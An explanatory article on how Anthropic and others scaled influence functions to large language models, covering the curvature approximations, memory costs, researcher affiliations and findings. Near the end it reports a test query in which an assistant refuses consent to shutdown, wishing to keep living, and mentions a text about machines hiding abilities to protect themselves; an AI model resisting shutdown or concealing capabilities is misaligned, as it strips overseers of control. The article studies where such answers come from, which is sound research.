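# What Frontier Labs Add When They Scale Academic AI Safety Methods

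## Academic safety methods and what it takes to scale them

AI safety research looks for ways to detect and prevent harmful behavior by AI systems. Many of its methods started in universities or small research groups, which tested them on small models. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the strongest available. They later applied some of these methods to much larger models.

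An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example were added to or removed from its training data. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang of Stanford University brought it to neural networks in 2017. Before 2023, the largest models it had been used on had 300 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), a paper from Anthropic, applied it to a model with 52 billion, about 170 times as many.

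The earlier record also came from a company. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) worked at Google Research, and the largest models in their paper, *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, were vision transformers, networks that process images. Universities had contributed the idea and demonstrations on much smaller models. One of Koh and Liang's test networks, which the Google team rebuilt for comparison, has about 3,000 parameters. The companies had more computers, but those alone would not have been enough to scale influence functions, for reasons that also apply to other safety methods.

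### How developers train and release models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text z made of T tokens, and a model whose parameters go together under the symbol θ, the loss is

L(z, θ) = − Σ log P(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1); θ), summed over t = 1 to T,

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss. A token to which it gave a probability of 1% adds about 4.6.

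The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, so at two bytes per number, the gradient for a 52-billion-parameter model takes up 104 gigabytes.

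Developers train models in stages. Pretraining, which comes first and uses the most computation, teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Most of a model's parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the network, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model. With a closed model, outsiders send text to the developer's servers and get text back. An open-weight release can still leave out the code and the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) reserves the term "open source" in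 its glossary for models whose developers also publish essentials such as these.

Before releasing a model, developers attack it to find failures, which is called red-teaming. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attack scenarios in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends on the strength of the attacks as well as on the model, so a low rate against weak attacks is weak evidence that the model is safe. Developers report these results in a system card, the document on safety tests that accompanies a release.

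### Why a method can fail on a larger model

For some methods, the memory and computation required grow faster than the model does. Computing an influence requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of the parameters. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so storing it takes memory proportional to the square of the parameter count. Inverting it takes arithmetic proportional to the cube, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. For the 3,000-parameter network, the Hessian has 9 million entries, which take up 18 megabytes at two bytes each. For 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 sextillion entries, which take up about five billion terabytes. Going from 300 million parameters to 52 billion multiplies the storage by about 30,000 and the arithmetic for inversion by about five million.

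Well before 2023, researchers could avoid writing out the matrix by using an iterative solver, which approaches the answer in small steps. The computation per step grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But Grosse and colleagues point out that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The researcher must then also compute a gradient for every training example under consideration. Searching a whole pretraining corpus this way would cost as much as pretraining the model, which they put in the millions of dollars at the time, and each new question about the model's output would require another search.

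Memory can be the first limit on scaling data attribution. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) calculates that for a model of about 7 billion parameters, the gradients of 10,000 training examples need roughly 140 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues could keep only a handful of full gradients in memory, and saving the rest to disk would not have helped, because reading a gradient back takes longer than recomputing it. Handling the curvature more efficiently does not solve this problem, and *LoRIF* (2026) lists storing or recomputing gradients as a separate bottleneck.

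University researchers hit these limits early. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights of a 52-billion-parameter model and two of its gradients would fill all four.

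Scaling also makes influence estimates harder to check. On a small model, a researcher can find the true influence of a training example by training once with it and once without it, then taking the difference in loss. Schioppa and colleagues call this infeasible for large datasets because it requires a new training run for every example, and even a shortcut that trains on random subsets of the data can take thousands of runs. They used two indirect tests instead. In one, they deliberately corrupted part of the training data and measured how well the method identified the corrupted examples. In the other, they removed the examples with the highest scores and measured the change in the model's performance. These tests can expose a bad method, but they don't measure the true influence of any particular example.

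The gap persists in newer work. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a rival technique and tests how it scales on Pythia, a public family of language models. Retraining became impractical there, so the paper compares only the computing requirements of the two techniques. The new technique was about a hundred times faster on the largest models, but which of the two is more accurate at that size remains an open question.

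Unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove some piece of knowledge, is also hard to evaluate at scale. The natural comparison is a second model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that retraining a frontier-scale model is often prohibitively expensive, and asks researchers who lack this comparison to justify whatever they use instead. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most experiments have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether the methods carry over to larger ones.

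A method may also rest on assumptions that hold only in the laboratory. The classical theory of influence functions assumes that training has run until the loss settles at a single lowest point. To meet this assumption with the 3,000-parameter network, Schioppa and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps, longer than usual, and added a penalty on large weights so that the curvature matrix had the property the formula requires. Developers of large models usually stop training well before the loss settles, partly to save money and partly because a model that trains too long fits its examples too closely. The formula can still be computed for such a model, but it is less clear what the result means.

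The last obstacle is that outsiders may lack the materials these methods need. Influence functions require the weights and the training data, and users of a closed model have neither. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists access to parameters as a benefit of open release because some interpretability and alignment research requires it, but it acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a training run from the weights alone. TracIn, a simpler relative of influence functions, compares gradients across snapshots of the model saved during training, and Schioppa and colleagues note that developers of public models usually provide only the final one. More compute would not give a university team any of these materials, and compute is short as well. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes recent advances as dependent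 on proprietary data and compute that universities cannot obtain on comparable terms.

### Who does the work

Academics and lab researchers wrote some of these papers together. The three core researchers on the 52-billion-parameter paper, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, were affiliated with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Most of their coauthors were at Anthropic, and the team used crowdworkers to summarize the influential training texts the method found. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous knowledge from models, lists affiliations with Anthropic, Anthropic's fellowship program, Imperial College London, the University of Edinburgh and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley.

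Fellowships also blur the line between academic and lab research. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, who work under its researchers for four months with about $15,000 a month for compute. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) had an author supported by both this program and MATS, which pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors. Its acknowledgments credit one person's help with compute for making the project about ten times faster.

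Lab funding does not always come with access to a lab's internal systems. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 cohorts of fellows that they would mostly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI (2026) offers fellows in its program, which began in September 2026, a stipend, mentors and compute support, but no access to internal systems. A fellow's paper may therefore carry a lab's name but report an experiment that a university group could run if it had $15,000 a month to spend.

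Mixed teams are common across AI research as a whole. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 by author affiliation. They found 18,335 papers with only academic authors, 2,594 with only industry authors and 7,441 with both. Among these papers, those with a company author were almost three times as likely to have an academic coauthor as not. The researchers could not resolve the affiliations of another 16,462 papers, but they checked 50 of those by hand and found that 30% were mixed. Academics and company researchers still write together less often than they would if teams of the same sizes formed at random. These counts cover all of AI, and mixed teams may be more or less common in safety research.

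Because of this overlap, "academic" is most useful as a label for where a method was first published and what size of model it was tested on, and "lab" as a label for whose models, data and compute a later experiment used.

### Four questions about each case

It is hard to tell from the size of a frontier lab's model whether the lab added routine engineering or new research. Four narrower questions are easier to answer, and the same work can do well on one and badly on another.

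1. Did the algorithm change? A lab that runs a published procedure on more machines has done engineering, perhaps very difficult engineering. Where some step becomes impossible at the larger size, somebody has to replace it. The replacement may be new, or it may come from another academic paper whose authors had a different use in mind.

2. Did scale show something that small models could not? This was the stated motive for the 52-billion-parameter study: in Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the company explained that most of the phenomena it cared about do not emerge until larger scales. The way to test such a claim is to run the same experiment at several sizes, as the study did with models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. A result that already appears in the smallest of them did not need a frontier lab.

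3. Could outsiders repeat it? A full repetition takes the same weights, and often the same data and code. Researchers without them can try the method on an open-weight model, which tests whether the method works but cannot confirm what the lab found inside its own model.

4. Did it affect a release? A result can appear in a system card without having changed anything. Better evidence would be a launch that the developer delayed, a safeguard that it added, or a threshold, fixed in advance, that the result had to meet.

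## Influence functions: approximating curvature in a 52-billion-parameter model

At 52 billion parameters, the curvature matrix and the training gradients were both hard to compute. Grosse and colleagues approximated the curvature with a method that university researchers had designed to speed up training. They also reused the same training gradient computations for many questions about the model.

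### Deriving the formula

Training tries to minimize the average loss over N training texts:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ), summed over i = 1 to N.

Let θ* be the parameters at the minimum, and suppose for now that there is only one minimum and that training reaches it. Giving some text z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum to θ*(ε), which minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/N adds one copy of z to the training set, and setting it to −1/N removes one.

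The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The ∇J term becomes H · dθ*/dε, where H is the Hessian of J. The other term becomes ∇L(z, θ*), because everything else in it carries a factor of ε and vanishes. Rearranging gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

To estimate the effect of adding z, multiply this by 1/N.

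We can check the formula on a model with one parameter, θ, which estimates the average of 100 numbers. The loss on each number x is (θ − x)²/2, so the average loss is lowest when θ equals the average of the numbers, and H is 1. If we add a number that is 10 above the average, the formula predicts that θ will rise by 10/100, or 0.1. The true rise is 10/101, or about 0.099.

Researchers usually care less about the parameters than about something the model does. Call that quantity f(θ). Grosse and colleagues chose the log-probability that the model gives to a particular completion of a particular prompt, a pair they call a query. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

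I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive value means that adding z to the training set would make the completion more likely.

The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, first computed H⁻¹∇f, which depends only on the query, and then took its dot product with each training gradient. With 10 million candidate texts, this takes one multiplication by the inverse Hessian instead of 10 million. Early statisticians did not need this shortcut because their problems were small. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg with 24 examples and 10 parameters, where H is easy to invert exactly.

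### Networks that have not reached a minimum

Large neural networks have many minima, and training usually stops before it reaches one. Both facts cause problems for H⁻¹. The curvature matrix H has a set of directions, called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. If a direction runs along a flat valley of equally good solutions, its eigenvalue is zero and H has no inverse. Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues can be negative, which means the loss curves downward in those directions and the formula can move the parameters the wrong way.

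Koh and Liang dealt with this by damping, or adding a small constant λ to every eigenvalue. They also gave a reason to trust the result away from a minimum. After z is added, one Newton step moves the parameters to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. Part of that move comes from unfinished training and is the same for every text. The rest comes from z and is its influence, so comparisons between texts still make sense. On an unconverged image network with 2,616 parameters, their predictions correlated at 0.86 with the effects of actual retraining. But they started each retraining run from the parameters they already had, which turned out to matter.

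Later tests against retraining from scratch went badly, and some researchers concluded that influence functions were too fragile for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Starting point: retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current parameters.
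- Damping: adding λ has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- Unfinished training: if the network had not converged, further training changes it for reasons unrelated to the removed example.
- Linearization: the formula extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight to a whole example.
- Solver error: researchers only approximate the multiplication by the inverse matrix.

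They measured each source of mismatch between influence estimates and retraining by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, from models that ranged from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. In the neural networks, most of the mismatch came from the starting point for retraining, damping and unfinished training. For most networks, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The calculation was therefore fairly accurate, but it approximated something other than the effect of retraining without the example.

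Bae and colleagues named that other target the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θ_s be the parameters at the point where training stopped. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖².

D_i, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's predictions on training example i have moved from its predictions at θ_s. For a language model, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The PBRF describes a trained model that trains a little more on z, with a penalty for changing its other predictions and another, the last term, for moving its parameters.

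When ε is zero, every remaining term is zero at θ_s and positive or zero everywhere else. The stopping point is therefore a minimum of this new objective, however early the developer stopped. Repeating the derivation from there gives

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ_s)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_s),

where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, the average over the training data of Jᵀ H_out J. J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has one more term, which comes from the bending of the outputs themselves and is proportional to the slope of the loss at the outputs. In the PBRF that slope is zero at θ_s, so the extra term drops out. For this reason *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped formula the exact influence for the PBRF instead of an approximation to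 the classical one. G also has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is for language models, so G + λI always has an inverse.

The influence estimates matched the new target, the PBRF, much better than they matched retraining from scratch. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, their correlation was −0.55 with retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81.

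But the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is a less ambitious target than retraining. It describes small changes near the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss reorganizations of the network during training, such as several layers changing together to form a new circuit. They tested their calculations against the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF describes real training.

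### Why curvature matters: an example with two parameters

For example, a model might have two parameters and a diagonal Gauss–Newton Hessian with entries 10 and 0.1, so the loss rises steeply when the first parameter changes and barely rises when the second does. Suppose the damping is 0.1, the query gradient is (1, 1), and the gradients of two training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The simplest score for each training example is the dot product of its gradient with the query gradient, which is 1 for both examples.

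With curvature, the matrix to invert is diag(10.1, 0.2). The example that pushes on the steep parameter now scores 1/10.1, or about 0.099, and the example that pushes on the flat parameter scores 1/0.2, or 5. (These are magnitudes; the minus sign in the formula applies to both.) The two scores were equal without curvature and now differ by a factor of about 50.

If one example pulls the steep parameter away from its best value, the loss on many other examples rises, so the parameter moves very little. Few other examples depend on the flat parameter, so the same pull moves it much further. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

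The scores also depend on the amount of damping. Without damping, they would be 0.1 and 10. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue, which here would be 0.505, giving scores of about 0.095 and 1.65. With very heavy damping, λ is much larger than both curvatures, and the ranking returns to that of the plain dot product.

In this example each parameter has its own curvature, so applying the inverse takes two divisions. In a real network the steep and flat directions are mixtures of many parameters, so the calculation has three steps: rewriting the gradient in terms of the eigenvectors, dividing each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and converting back to the original parameters. Nobody can compute the exact eigenvectors for billions of parameters, so researchers must either approximate them or use a method that avoids them.

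### The iterative solver

Koh and Liang avoided computing the eigenvectors by using LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced for training convex models. LiSSA relies on multiplying G by a vector without writing G out, which takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient.

Let v be the query gradient. Starting from r_0 = v, the algorithm repeats

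r_j = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) r_(j−1),

where G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of training data and α is a constant small enough to keep the numbers from blowing up. After enough steps, α r_j settles near (G + λI)⁻¹v. The same idea works for ordinary numbers: for x between 0 and 2, adding up 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² and so on gives 1/x without any division.

The two-parameter example shows why this can take so long. The steepest direction limits α to at most about 1/10.1. In the flat direction, where the damped curvature is 0.2, each step then removes only about 2% of the remaining error, so it takes about 230 steps to get within 1% of the right answer. If the damped curvature there were 0.002, it would take about 23,000 steps. More damping speeds this up, but it also moves the answer further from the effect of retraining.

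Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps each for a model with 7,840 parameters. Each step used a single image, so the whole calculation took less computation than one pass through their 55,000 training images. For a large language model, thousands of such steps take a lot of computation, and the result applies to only one query because v changes with each query.

Schioppa and colleagues scaled influence functions to 300 million parameters with a different iterative method, Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the few directions with the strongest curvature. Each later query then takes much less computation, but the method discards the flat directions. In the two-parameter example, keeping only the strongest direction would give the more influential training example a score of zero.

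### K-FAC: one layer at a time

Grosse and colleagues replaced the solver with a compact approximation of G that they could invert directly. Their approximation starts from Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse developed at the University of Toronto to make training faster and described in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015).

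K-FAC uses another way of writing G. For each training example, it draws an answer at random from the model's predicted probabilities and computes the gradient as if that answer were correct. For language models and many other networks, the average product of this gradient and its transpose, known as the Fisher information matrix, equals G. Using the true answers instead gives a different matrix with less useful properties.

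K-FAC then makes two approximations. One ignores interactions between layers. This reduces G to one block per layer, and the researcher can invert each block separately.

The other approximation concerns the inside of a block. Consider a layer that turns M inputs into P outputs by means of a weight matrix W. For a single token, let a be the list of inputs and g the gradient with respect to the outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is then a_i g_j, a simple product. For two weights, one from i to j and the other from k to l, the entry of G is the average of

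a_i a_k g_j g_l.

K-FAC replaces this average of a product with the average of a_i a_k times the average of g_j g_l. The input averages form an M × M matrix A, and the gradient averages form a P × P matrix S. K-FAC approximates the whole block by their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S.

Nobody ever has to write out that large matrix. If V is a gradient for the layer, arranged with P rows and M columns like the weights, then

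(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ applied to V = S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

Two small inversions and two matrix multiplications replace the inversion of the whole block.

Replacing the average of a product with a product of averages would be exact if the inputs and the gradients were statistically independent, but in general they are not. Martens and Grosse call this replacement a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions. When they compared it with the exact matrix for a small network, it captured the matrix's coarse structure.

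### The eigenvalue correction

K-FAC can underestimate curvature when large values of a and g occur together. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a and g both equal 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half. The averages of a² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 8.

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) proposed eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, which has three steps.

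1. Compute A and S as before, and find their eigenvectors. Call the matrices of eigenvectors Q_A and Q_S. Together they define a set of MP directions for the layer, as many as it has weights.
2. Discard the eigenvalues that K-FAC gives to those directions. Each one is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S, so only M + P separate numbers determine all MP of them.
3. Measure the curvature along each direction directly. Project the sampled gradients onto the direction, square the results and average them. Store these averages in a table Λ, which has P rows and M columns.

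The damped inverse then follows the procedure from the example with two parameters:

(G + λI)⁻¹ applied to V ≈ Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ.

Read from the inside out, the formula converts the gradient to the new directions, divides each entry by its own curvature plus λ (⊘ means entry-by-entry division), and converts the result back. In the tiny case above, EK-FAC would store the correct value, 8.

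George and colleagues proved that no other eigenvalues for these directions give a matrix closer to G, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries, so EK-FAC is never further from G than K-FAC is. They also warned that a better approximation of G does not guarantee a better result after inversion, because dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies any error in it.

Later evidence on the correction is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026), which worked with compressed gradients, dropped the correction because it needs another pass over the training data and did not clearly improve the results. But in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), EK-FAC agreed almost perfectly with the exact calculation on problems small enough to allow the comparison.

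### Adapting the method to language models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of their models. A transformer, the usual design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. But the calculation treats all other parameters, including the attention weights, as fixed, so it misses any influence that passes through them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also fits EK-FAC to MLP layers.

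The model reads the real training text as input, and the sampled answer at each position is a token drawn at random from the model's predictions. This token serves only as the target and is never added to the input. The loss must be summed over tokens, not averaged as many developers do, because the equality between G and the sampled gradients depends on the sum.

The harder problem is that a language model uses the same weights at every position in a text. K-FAC assumes that a layer's gradient is a single product of its inputs and output gradients. For a text of T tokens, the gradient is the sum of T such products, and the curvature depends on how they are related. The curvature of the sum is T times that of one token if the tokens' gradients are independent with an average of zero, but T² times if they are identical. For the 512-token texts in this study, that is a 512-fold difference.

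No single correction factor would work, because the directions differ in how correlated they are across tokens. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar may be nearly independent from one token to the next, while those related to a text's topic may stay correlated across the whole text.

In *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, Grosse and Martens (2016) solved a similar problem for image networks, which reuse the same weights at every location in an image. They made extra statistical assumptions, as Martens and others later did for recurrent networks. It was unclear whether such assumptions would hold for transformers.

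The 2023 paper used the eigenvalue correction instead. The researchers computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, and took the eigenvectors from them. They then measured the curvature along each direction using the exact gradient, summed over all tokens in the text. A direction with strongly correlated tokens therefore gets a large eigenvalue without any assumption about the correlation. The directions still come from the independence assumption, so they may not line up well with the true ones.

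George and colleagues introduced the correction to make K-FAC's product of averages more accurate and to let researchers update the curvature estimate with little computation during training. In the 2023 paper, the correction also replaced the new statistical model that each type of network had previously required.

### The memory for one layer

An MLP layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, not counting biases. The exact curvature block has an entry for every pair of weights, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ in all. At two bytes each, they would fill about 9,000 terabytes.

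EK-FAC stores three tables for this layer:

| Table | Size | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors for the inputs, Q_A | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Eigenvectors for the output gradients, Q_S | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268.4 million |
| Corrected eigenvalues, Λ | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67.1 million |
| Total | | 352.3 million |

The total is about 700 megabytes, roughly 13 million times less than the exact block, but it still contains 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. In general this ratio is M/P + P/M + 1, which has a minimum of 3 when a layer has as many inputs as outputs.

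For a 52-billion-parameter model with just over half of its parameters in MLP layers of this shape, EK-FAC would need to store about 137 billion numbers, or more than 270 gigabytes. To reduce this, Grosse and colleagues made one more approximation for their largest model. They split each layer's input vector and output-gradient vector in half and ignored correlations between the halves. For the layer above, this cuts the eigenvector tables by half and brings the layer's total down to about 210 million numbers, or 3.1 times the weights. On their 810-million-parameter model, the split changed the influence estimates only slightly.

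Computing the eigenvectors is the most computationally demanding step, but it happens only once for each model. After that, each new query takes a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA has to start over. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) fitted EK-FAC for 10,000 iterations and ran LiSSA for between 500 and 10,000, with 32 examples per iteration in both cases. Fitting EK-FAC can thus take about as many iterations as answering one query carefully with LiSSA, but LiSSA would have to repeat that work for every further query.

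### Searching the training data

A fast way to handle curvature does not make the training gradients any cheaper. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce their cost.

The simpler one was to look only at texts that share words with the query. They ranked the training texts with TF-IDF, a classic technique from search engines, and computed influences only for the top 10,000. In the version they used, a text earns points for each query token it contains, and rarer tokens are worth more. If C is the number of texts in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token, the token is worth

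log( (C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1 ).

In a corpus of a million texts, a token that appears in half of them is worth about 0.7 points, and one that appears in a hundred is worth about 9.2. Each token counts once per text, however often it appears there.

Filtering training texts by the words they share with a query reduces the computation each query needs, but it biases the results. One aim of the study was to find out whether large models learn from texts that are related to a query in meaning but share few words with it, and the filter removes most such texts before anyone computes their influence. The filter also makes queries hard to compare. If two queries turn up different influential texts, the model may have learned the two behaviors from different sources, or the filter may have selected different candidates.

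The alternative, query batching, keeps the unfiltered data and reuses each training text's gradient for every query, since that gradient does not depend on the query. For 100 queries and 10 million texts, this means computing 10 million training gradients instead of a billion. But the processed query gradients, (G + λI)⁻¹∇f, must all be in memory when each training gradient is computed, and each query gradient is as large as the part of the model under study.

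The researchers compressed the query gradients to fit them in memory. The gradient of a layer is a sum of one product per token, so a short query produces a low-rank matrix, which can be rebuilt from a few pairs of columns and rows. In theory, the entry-by-entry division in EK-FAC destroys this property, but in practice the processed gradients still compressed well. Grosse and colleagues kept 32 pairs for each matrix and found that the influence scores hardly changed, including on the 52-billion-parameter model. For the layer in the memory calculation, 32 pairs take 32 × (4,096 + 16,384) numbers, or about 655,000, which is about a hundredth of the 67 million in the full matrix. This let them hold hundreds of queries in memory at once.

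The researchers also had to decide how much data to scan. They used the distribution of influence scores in a smaller sample to estimate how many random texts they would need to find ten as influential as the ten best from the TF-IDF filter. They estimated about 5 million for most queries and scanned at least 10 million. Ten million texts of 512 tokens each contain about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They acknowledge that they probably missed some texts with more influence than the ones they found, and that computing training gradients still took far more compute than any other step in most of their experiments.

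### What the 2023 paper added

Most of the mathematics came from university researchers: Koh and Liang, Martens and Grosse, and the team behind the PBRF. George and colleagues worked mainly at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, though some were also at Facebook AI Research. Roger Grosse co-wrote the K-FAC, PBRF and 52-billion-parameter papers, so the ideas reached Anthropic partly through someone who had helped develop them.

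The 2023 paper was the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. Its inventors designed the approximation for training, but it suits influence functions better. During training, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so developers have to keep recomputing the factors and their inverses. An influence study uses a finished model, so it can compute them once and reuse them for every query.

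Grosse and colleagues also contributed the treatment of correlated tokens, the split into halves for the largest model, and query batching with compressed gradients. Filtering was less new, and they note that Guo and colleagues had narrowed the candidates with a nearest-neighbor search in 2021. None of these changes to the algorithm requires a frontier lab. The experiments in the 2025 comparison of EK-FAC with LiSSA ran on one machine with two 80-gigabyte GPUs, and all but one experiment needed only one GPU. The lab's resources mattered for applying the method at full size, which required the weights of a 52-billion-parameter model, texts from its pretraining data, and enough compute to calculate gradients for 10 million of those texts.

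## Influence functions: what the large models showed and who has repeated it

### Checking the estimates

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of retraining. Retraining would have taken far too much compute, and influence functions approximate the PBRF rather than the result of retraining.

Finding the PBRF means minimizing a new training objective, which the researchers could not be confident of doing accurately for a large model. They therefore also trained small networks on five public datasets (two for regression and three of images), where they could run the minimization until it converged. For an 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated the PBRF with many training steps.

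In each test they estimated the influence of 500 training examples on one measurement and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. They repeated the small tests for 10 measurements and averaged the language model's results over five queries. They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA, the older iterative solver, and with a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC and LiSSA both beat the dot product on every task. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several measurements.

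The researchers used both EK-FAC and the dot product to search 100,000 training texts for influences on the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index." A key term from the sentence appeared in 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 texts and 10 of the dot product's. The dot product's top-ranked text was a glossary of damage terms for used cars.

This check stopped at 810 million parameters, about 1/64 the size of the largest model in the study. It also does not show, at any size, whether adding a text to pretraining would change a model as the estimate predicts.

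The researchers made one check on the largest model. They picked six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*, and searched unfiltered training data for the texts that most influenced the completions. The top results always contained the passage itself. This makes gross errors at 52 billion parameters unlikely, but exact quotation is the easiest kind of influence to detect.

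### What changed with size

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would like to keep living and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, all 20 of the most influential texts shared short strings of words with this exchange and had little or nothing else to do with it. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing." For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal asks the departing crew to stay. The second described a man close to dying of thirst. Both have few words in common with the exchange, but they share its theme of wanting to survive.

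Other queries showed the same shift. In one, the assistant planned how to make as many paperclips as possible. For the small model, one influential text was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times, while for the large model, one was an article about machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves. The language of a text also mattered less in larger models. English texts had almost no influence on translated versions of two queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

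The evidence for this shift is mostly examples that the researchers read and interpreted. They also excluded texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, without knowing whether those scores were errors or real influence. Crowdworkers who knew nothing else about the experiment judged a majority of the top texts relevant to their queries, which makes selective reading a less likely explanation.

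### Results that did not need the largest model

Grosse and colleagues also measured how concentrated the influence was. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the texts they scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They call this a crude measure because it ignores negative influence, and suspect that it understates the concentration. But they scanned millions of texts, so the top 1% is still tens of thousands, and no single text mattered much. In the 52-billion-parameter model, texts rarely scored above 0.1, the influence that would make the whole completion about 10% more likely. Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical answers draw on many texts rather than a few memorized ones.

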